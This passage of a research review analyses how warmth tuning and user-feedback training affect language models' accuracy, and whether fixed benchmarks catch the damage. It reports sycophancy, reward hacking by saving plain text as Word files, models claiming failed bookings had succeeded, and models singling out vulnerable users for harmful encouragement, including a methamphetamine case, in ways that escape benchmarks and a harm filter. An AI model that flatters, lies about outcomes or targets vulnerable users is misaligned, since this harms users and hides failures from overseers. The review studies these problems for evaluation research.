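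Ibrahim and colleagues report that the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, except for Llama 8B. But GPT-4o's drop of 2.1 points is also too large to be sampling error if they used the full test, since z is about 4.7 even without pairing the two models' answers by question. More importantly, changes in MMLU scores didn't predict which models became less accurate on the bare free-answer questions. Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU but almost nothing on those questions. Mistral-Small's error rate on them nearly doubled, although its MMLU score stayed exactly the same.

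The questions with no added mood or belief also came from fixed question sets, and they revealed a problem in four of the five models. The average loss was 6.8 points on these questions and 14.7 points when the user was both sad and mistaken. So nearly half of the loss that MMLU missed was visible without any mood or belief, when the model wrote an answer instead of choosing a letter.

Even free-answer questions can mislead. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested some models without further training, using a system prompt that asked for warmth. In the 2025 version, this prompt raised Llama 70B's accuracy on bare questions from 78.1% to 82.5%. When the questions included a user's sadness and false belief, the same prompt lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 68.2%. A developer who tested only bare questions would have concluded that the prompt made the model more accurate for everyone.

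### Whether warmth is to blame

Fine-tuning of any kind can lower scores, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The contrast is clearest in Qwen, which they trained with identical settings in both styles. When users were sad and mistaken, the warm version's error rate rose by 27.5 points, while the cold version's rose by 0.2.

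They also ruled out answer length as the main cause. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect on bare questions from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The cold control has limitations. It did not include Mistral-Small, the model with the largest drop in accuracy on bare questions. For GPT-4o, the cold training used a lower learning rate than the warm training, and smaller updates tend to do less damage. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledge that cold text may differ from warm text in ways other than warmth.

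Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They rebuilt the training data at a larger scale (15,870 conversations) and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either the warm rewrites or ChatGPT's original replies. Averaged over the three models, training on the original replies lowered scores by 7 points on TriviaQA, 7 on TruthfulQA and 5 on MedQA. Training on the warm rewrites lowered them by 7, 6 and 5, so the change of tone did not add to the decline on these tests.

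The two findings are compatible. Training a model to imitate text can cause forgetting even when the text is accurate, and Shi and colleagues trained small models on about ten times as much text. Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in both studies, lost almost nothing on bare questions after the lighter warmth training but lost 6 points on TriviaQA after the heavier one. With less training and larger models, general forgetting may be small enough for the effect of tone to be visible.

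Shi and colleagues did not test those models on questions that included a user's mood or false belief, the conditions in which Ibrahim and colleagues had found the most harm. They built a test called EMOFACT, which adds sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 questions, and ran it on two untuned models and on warm versions trained with different data. The remarks changed scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA by no more than 5 points, and the warm versions were no more sensitive to them than the untuned models. This partly fails to replicate the sadness result, but the scores are averaged over four emotions and the users stated no mistaken beliefs.

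The largest drop in EMOFACT was in an untuned model, Llama, whose accuracy on open medical questions fell from 43% to 29%. This was partly because it sometimes directed distressed users to crisis services instead of answering, though it may well have been able to answer correctly.

### Whether people reward agreement

Warmth training is relevant to user feedback only if users reward the same behaviour. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) made the first detailed case that raters reward it. The researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful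 answers.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" reports sycophancy in all five chat assistants tested. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked if it was sure. These are old models, and each had gone through several kinds of training, so the results don't isolate the effect of human feedback.

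Sharma and colleagues sampled many answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model for Claude 2 scored highest. These answers were less truthful than the ones the same reward model picked when its input included a request for truthful answers. The reward model could therefore score truthful answers higher, but by default it sometimes scored agreement with the user higher. Optimising harder against the reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

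In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this agreement is appropriate because users are often right. They graded how agreeable each answer was in three preference datasets and sorted the users' claims by whether they were valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

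| User's claim | HH-RLHF (hired raters) | Chatbot Arena (public votes) | Community Alignment (raters in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and in HH-RLHF it is strongest where the user is right. The Chatbot Arena votes, the closest of the three to user feedback, are more worrying because voters favoured agreement most when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Their preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 points on high-stakes ones.

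Training a model on appropriate agreement can also encourage it to agree with invalid claims. If most users' claims are valid, a reward model can predict their preferences fairly well by learning to reward agreement, and it will then reward agreement with the invalid claims too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not train a reward model on these datasets to test it.

The best evidence on people's reactions comes from experiments on personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. Those who got endorsement rated the answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to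 use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

The study included no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. Disputes with friends also have no set of correct answers to score against. Someone who asks for a date or a dosage may care more about accuracy, and may find out later that the answer was wrong.

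In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from agreement. Agreement raised ratings of quality and willingness to return, while a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on either. This suggests that users may reward agreement whatever the tone, although Meta's Love reactions did favour cheerful replies.

### From tone training to user feedback

Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to imitate rewritten text, without any user ratings. Their results could overstate the risk from preference tuning, because imitation tends to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning on a model's own answers. They could also understate it, because GPT-4o was instructed to keep the facts unchanged in the rewrites, so the training data did little to encourage the models to endorse false beliefs. User feedback does encourage this when users give a thumbs up to wrong answers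 they agree with.

A small experiment by Shi and colleagues comes closer to preference tuning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy. Its responses became more empathetic, but it recalled fewer facts and more often contradicted its own beliefs under pressure. They ran the experiment only once and describe it as preliminary.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using an AI judge's scores as the reward. They selected values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make the judge favour sycophantic answers. After 1,000 steps, models trained with judges prompted to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 3 points more often than models trained with judges prompted to suppress them. When the values were picked at random, emphasising them sometimes increased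 inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Rewarding a model for sounding kind can increase its agreement with mistaken users, but the increase was small even with values chosen to produce it.

All these rewards came from AI judges. The missing experiment is to tune a model on users' own reactions, then test it on the same factual questions with and without a user's stated belief.

### Attempts at a fix

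Shi and colleagues reduced the factual losses by choosing training examples closer to the tests. They trained the same three models on 4,803 warm answers to prompts covering mathematics, medicine, safety and other subjects. Llama's scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA did not change. But many of the prompts came from the training portions of the benchmarks they tested, so the models had trained on similar questions. The method may do less for subjects missing from the training data.

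The Llama model tuned for warmth fell from 50% to 27% on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A second version, which used a firm tone for prompts that invited flattery and a warm one only for emotional support, scored 42%. On a separate sycophancy test, that version resisted the user's view in only 9.6% of cases, though that was up from 3.7% before tuning.

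*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another approach, which made models safer and kept them warmer than before tuning, though their MMLU scores still fell modestly. Developers seem to have better ways to reduce forgetting than to reduce agreement with mistaken users.

### What tests of a model alone can support

Some researchers draw a broader conclusion about testing. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

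> B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is everything the developer builds around it, such as prompts, memory and search, and C is the setting, including who the users are. A test of M alone can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

They give the example of two medical products that use the same model. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two products behave very differently, but any test of the model alone gives both the same score.

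In their own experiment, they gave three leading models the same instructions to help users check an answer. One model's score for this behaviour rose to the top of the scale, while another's did not change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that behaviour depended on context across 14 models. Placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, with no further training.

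Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined 16 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user verify it. This matters particularly for mistaken users, because a wrong answer that names its source gives them a chance to catch the error, but it gets the same score on a fixed question set as a wrong answer with no source.

The argument is sound, but it applies more to claims about a product's overall behaviour than to claims about what tuning changed. A developer who asks the same questions before and after tuning, with the same prompts and settings, holds S and C constant. Apart from chance, any change in the score comes from the tuning. The test can't show whether the change would be the same size under other conditions. In the warmth experiments, the change was about twice as large for sad and mistaken users as for users who asked only the question.

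Vishwarupe and colleagues consider tests of models useful for what they measure and do not want to abandon them. The warmth experiments depended on fixed question sets. Ibrahim and colleagues could attribute extra errors to a remark about sadness only because they also asked the same question, with the same accepted answer, without the remark.

A developer can therefore keep the questions and answer key fixed and vary the surrounding text. With the 1,625 questions that Ibrahim and colleagues used, a paired comparison can detect a change of 2.2 points in any one version if 10% of the answers switch between right and wrong. A difference in harm between two versions must be about 3.1 points to be detectable, if the errors in the two versions are independent. Both figures are well below the average effects of warmth training.

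How much weight to give each version depends on how often users write that way. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that messages combining an emotion, a belief and a factual question may be rare. If 5% of factual questions came from sad and mistaken users and the rest came bare, the average loss from warmth training would be 7.2 points, only slightly more than the 6.8 on bare questions, though the loss on questions from the sad and mistaken users would still be 14.7.

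## Simulated deployments that learn from users over time

When a company repeats the cycle of use, feedback and training, an error in one round can carry over into the next, because users are then reacting to the retrained model. Researchers mostly study such cycles with simulated users, which are language models playing the user. In one study, MMLU-Pro scores stayed within about a point of where they started. In two others, models learned to fail at their tasks or to manipulate a few vulnerable users.

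### One piece of feedback per task

In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents, which are models that use files and tools to complete tasks. Their main model, Google's small Gemma4-E4B-IT, worked through either 1,800 research tasks, such as checking a paper's claims against its code, or 2,000 office tasks involving spreadsheets and other company files. It attempted each task once and received one piece of feedback per attempt.

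The feedback came from a larger Gemma model, which used a hidden checklist for each task to give a score from 0 to 1 and a written comment. The checklist gave this simulated user much more information about whether the work was right than a real user often has. But when it judged only the text of a submission, an agent could earn partial credit by saving plain text under a Word file's name. This reward hacking grew during training, and Tan and colleagues stopped it by giving a score of zero to any submission without a valid file.

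They compared two ways of updating the model's weights. REINFORCE++ trains on the submitted attempt and the user's score. Their own method, Self-Rewarded Exploration (SRE), gets more practice out of each piece of feedback:

1. After the user responds, the model makes seven more attempts at the task in copies of the original workspace.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the task, the submitted attempt and the feedback, and writes its own checklist.
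3. The frozen copy scores each new attempt against this checklist three times, and the median becomes the reward.
4. GRPO reinforces the attempts with above-average rewards.

The table shows percentage scores before and after training. The second column is for 200 new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks.

| Training | New tasks of the same kind | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
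| Research, REINFORCE++ | 21.30 → 36.95 | 66.51 → 66.22 | 55.05 → 53.03 |
| Research, SRE | 21.30 → 41.22 | 66.51 → 67.57 | 55.05 → 58.59 |
| Office, REINFORCE++ | 40.24 → 44.54 | 66.51 → 66.48 | 55.05 → 54.55 |
| Office, SRE | 40.24 → 46.81 | 66.51 → 66.11 | 55.05 → 56.06 |

The research runs are more informative because the training clearly changed what the model could do. Even if 20% of the MMLU-Pro answers switched between right and wrong, the 90% confidence interval for every run stays within two points of the starting score. With a margin of one point, both REINFORCE++ runs still pass an equivalence test. The office run with SRE narrowly fails because its interval includes drops of up to 1.07 points.

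The 1.06-point gain after SRE on research tasks might be real. It is statistically significant if fewer than about 35% of the answers changed, or fewer than about 22% after Holm's correction for four runs. But the model answered each question once, with some randomness in sampling, so a fair number of answers would have changed even without training. The largest gain on GPQA Diamond, 3.54 points, is seven questions, which is not significant if 20% of the answers changed (z = 1.1).

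Tan and colleagues also report a "general capabilities" average over seven benchmarks, which rose from 52.9 to 55.2 in the same run. Nearly half of that rise came from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 11.2 to 18.7. BBEH is scored by a harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores. For example, two tasks with scores of 2% and 40% have a harmonic mean of 3.8%, and raising the first score to 4% almost doubles the mean, to 7.3%. The BBEH gain may therefore reflect small improvements on a few very hard tasks.

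### What the steady scores leave out

The seven benchmarks include neither TruthfulQA nor a set of short factual questions such as SimpleQA. The model answered without tools or the memory it might have in a product. Tan and colleagues also trained a Qwen model, but the scores are for Gemma only. All four runs used accurate feedback.

They did train on misleading feedback in a shorter experiment with 320 research tasks. The score on new research tasks rose from 21.3% to 29.0% even when 80% of the comments were misleading. SRE reached 28.2% without any feedback, so it had mostly ignored the bad advice. One comment said to replace a correct figure of 7.8% with 12.5%, but the checklist still contained 7.8%. Another comment reversed a ranking, and the checklist ended up with the reversed order. However, only the comments were misleading, and the numerical scores stayed accurate. A real user who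 believes a wrong answer would probably get both the comment and the score wrong.

The user also contributed less to SRE than the name "single-feedback" suggests. In a full-length research run without user feedback, the model still reached 37.4% on new tasks, achieving about four fifths of the gain it made with feedback. SRE's steady MMLU-Pro score is therefore mainly evidence about practice that the model grades itself. The REINFORCE++ runs are better evidence about user feedback because their rewards came directly from the simulated user.

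Some of the improvement may be specific to this kind of task and this judge. The research run with SRE gained 19.9 points on new tasks that Tan and colleagues had built in the same way, but only 3.2 on AARRI-Bench, an outside set of 80 research tasks that a program checks. A second run with the training tasks in a different order gained 2.1. The outside tasks test somewhat different skills, so overfitting to the simulated user may not explain the whole gap.

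### Training every night on the day's work

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small models for much longer, in 127 runs of up to a simulated year. The exams used shopping and customer-service tasks rather than factual questions, so the results are not direct evidence about scores on sets such as MMLU, but they do show how mistakes in interpreting feedback can build up.

Most runs used a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day, the model tried to buy what 30 customers had asked for, and a judge chose which attempts were good enough to train on. At night, the model was trained to imitate those attempts, updating only a small set of added weights. It also trained again on recently chosen attempts. The test was a fixed set of 50 other shopping requests, scored from 0 to 100 by how well each purchase matched the request.

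The first experiment compared four judges and a model that never trained. The simulated shopper reacted plainly to the outcome.

| Judge | What it relies on | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The true outcome | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The simulated user's reaction, read without error | 41.6 |
| Self | The model's review of its own attempt | 27.0 |
| Both | The same review, with the user's words added | 23.1 |
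| None | No training | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves learned quickly and then got worse. Those using only their own review averaged 55 on day 7, nearly as high as models judged by the oracle, before falling to 27. When Kongsilp ran the "both" version for a year, its average peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. The comparison with the oracle is imperfect because every other judge let the model retry failed purchases and learn from the retries.

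The exam mostly measured whether the model completed a purchase. The model bought something on 19% of the tasks before training and on 99% after two weeks with the oracle, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before.

### When thanks counted as success

Kongsilp then built a "feedback sense", a separate frozen model that classifies the attempt as a success or failure based on the user's reaction. It is given the request, what the user did next and the user's words, but not the result. The first version worked fairly well with the plain-spoken shopper, averaging 39.7 on day 14 from at most seven lessons per run.

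The second version did poorly in three of five runs with a more realistic shopper, who could be vague or polite about failures. In one case, the shopper asked for men's size 6.5 loafers under $60. The model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The feedback sense gave this reaction the top score, so the model trained on the failed attempt. The three runs each trained on one to three such attempts on the first night. They scored 0 to 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57.

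A few lessons could do this much damage because the model had little else to learn from that night. An attempt that ends without a purchase also teaches the model not to buy. The model's failures then lead to more polite goodbyes, which the feedback sense can again wrongly count as success. In the three collapsed runs, at least 96% of all lessons were failed attempts.

The third version first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and cases where the user gave up as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. This test somewhat overstates the third version's accuracy, because Kongsilp had put an example almost identical to the loafers conversation in its labelling guide.

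Four of the five runs with the third version scored 53 to 60 on day 14, but the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. The other four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 with the oracle. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline. Limiting the oracle to two lessons a day would be a good test. Clear approval may be even rarer outside the simulation. The simulated shopper praised 40% of perfect purchases, whereas praise made up about 1% of user messages in the WildChat logs.

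### When the customer cannot see the result

Interpreting the user's words more accurately can't help if the user is wrong about what happened. Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, in which the model handles bookings, orders and phone plans for a customer played by Gemini 3 Flash. The customer sees the conversation but not the company's database.

In one conversation, a customer wanted every flight they had booked cancelled. The agent failed to do this, but the customer said that everything was perfect. The feedback sense correctly detected the customer's approval and accepted the conversation as a lesson with 99% confidence. Over the 30-day runs, 80% of the lessons it accepted came from conversations in which the agent failed and the customer thanked it anyway.

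After training on these lessons, the 1.7-billion-parameter models completed 4% of exam tasks, down from 23%. Training on failed tasks for which users had thanked the model probably explains only part of this drop, because models trained with the oracle also fell, from 23% to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% is not statistically significant. The clearest difference was on airline tasks, where the oracle runs ended at 35% and the other runs at 2%. The experiment did not include an untrained model for comparison.

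The score fell with the oracle even though every lesson was a real success. About three quarters of the lessons concerned airlines, and the larger model's score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. This looks like forgetting, and the nightly training may have contributed. It repeated up to 150 old lessons, nearly a month's worth, so the model was often trained on answers from earlier versions of itself. Chen and colleagues found that training on such outdated answers caused heavy forgetting.

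### The correlation with failed lessons

Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons usually had lower final exam scores (Spearman rank correlation −0.81). Among the 72 runs not judged by the oracle, the correlation was −0.61.

Kongsilp points out that the correlation is partly circular. A model that has already collapsed produces almost only failures, so a low score also raises the share of failed lessons. Much of the correlation also comes from differences between the judges. Among the self-judging runs alone, the share of failed lessons predicted the final score poorly.

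The first night is better evidence because all the models began at about the same level. Of the 20 shop runs that used a feedback sense, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 0 to 3. Of the other 13, twelve ended at 28 or above, and one that never learned anything ended at 6.

### Targeting the users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied what happens when users reward harmful answers, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users, which in most settings were the same kind of model. The simulated users rated conversations from 1 to 10, and the top sixteenth counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. Training used KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer.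 The updated model then had new conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a harmful habit and rewarded the model for encouraging it.

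Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users and behaved normally with the rest. In one example from a run where 10% of users responded this way, the model told a man addicted to methamphetamine that a small dose would get him through the week. When the researchers changed his profile to describe a more independent person, the model warned him about relapsing.

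Selecting conversations with extreme ratings may help explain why such a small group mattered. If the developer ranks all the conversations together and the vulnerable 2% of users give the highest ratings, those users supply about a third of the top sixteenth of conversations.

The simulated profiles made vulnerable users easy to recognise by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But in a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the model also learned to tell them apart by an arbitrary clue, whether their favourite colour was red or blue. When nothing in the profile or first message distinguished them, it relied on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes, acting harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

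### What the standard benchmarks missed

Standard benchmarks did not reliably detect this harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues used two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a toxicity test. Scores often barely changed even when the model had trained entirely on feedback from users who rewarded harm. When 2% of users rewarded harm, the scores no longer differed from the starting model's.

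One of the sycophancy tests is close to a factual test because it uses quiz questions with known answers. But the reported scores measure how much accuracy differs from the bare question when the user suggests an answer, so they would not have changed if training had lowered accuracy equally on every version of the questions.

Attempts to fix the behaviour could make it harder to detect. Mixing in conventional safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. In the booking task, filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings. But the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, and the filter often missed this.

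In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models on the choices of simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. Deceptive or otherwise harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and behaviour. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the gain was not limited to simulated shoppers. But the share of misleading pitches in that case rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, about three more in 1,024, which could easily be chance. El and Zou's experiment is related to the one by Williams and colleagues but does not repeat it, and it did not test whether models target particular users.

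### Whether a fixed test would reveal the problem

The experiments differ most in what the simulated user can check.

| Experiment | Source of feedback | What the source can see | Result on fixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | A larger model with a hidden checklist | The finished work and its requirements | MMLU-Pro nearly level |
| Kongsilp, shop | A simulated shopper, sometimes polite about failure | Whether the purchase was right | Shopping exam fell within a day in the worst runs |
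| Kongsilp, customer service | A simulated customer | The conversation, but not the database | Service exam fell over the month |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users, some of whom reward harm | The replies, but not the failed bookings | Sycophancy and toxicity scores often level |

The steady MMLU-Pro scores come from the experiment with the best-informed user, so they are weak evidence about products whose users can't check the answers, where feedback is most likely to reward errors.

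A fixed test can still work well if it covers the behaviour that the feedback changes. Kongsilp's shopping exam revealed the collapse immediately because it scored purchases against the request, regardless of what the shopper said. A general-knowledge test might have missed it, since a model can fail at shopping and still answer factual questions correctly.

Targeted harm is harder to detect because the test must also include the users being targeted. Among 1,000 test conversations with randomly chosen users, about 20 would involve the vulnerable 2%, so even if the model behaved harmfully in all 20, the overall rate of harmful behavior would rise by only two percentage points. A hundred conversations with vulnerable users would make the problem obvious, but the developer would first have to know which users to simulate.

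A general-knowledge test can miss new factual errors if it has no questions about them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that preference tuning could teach a model false facts while its score on a shortened MMLU fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.
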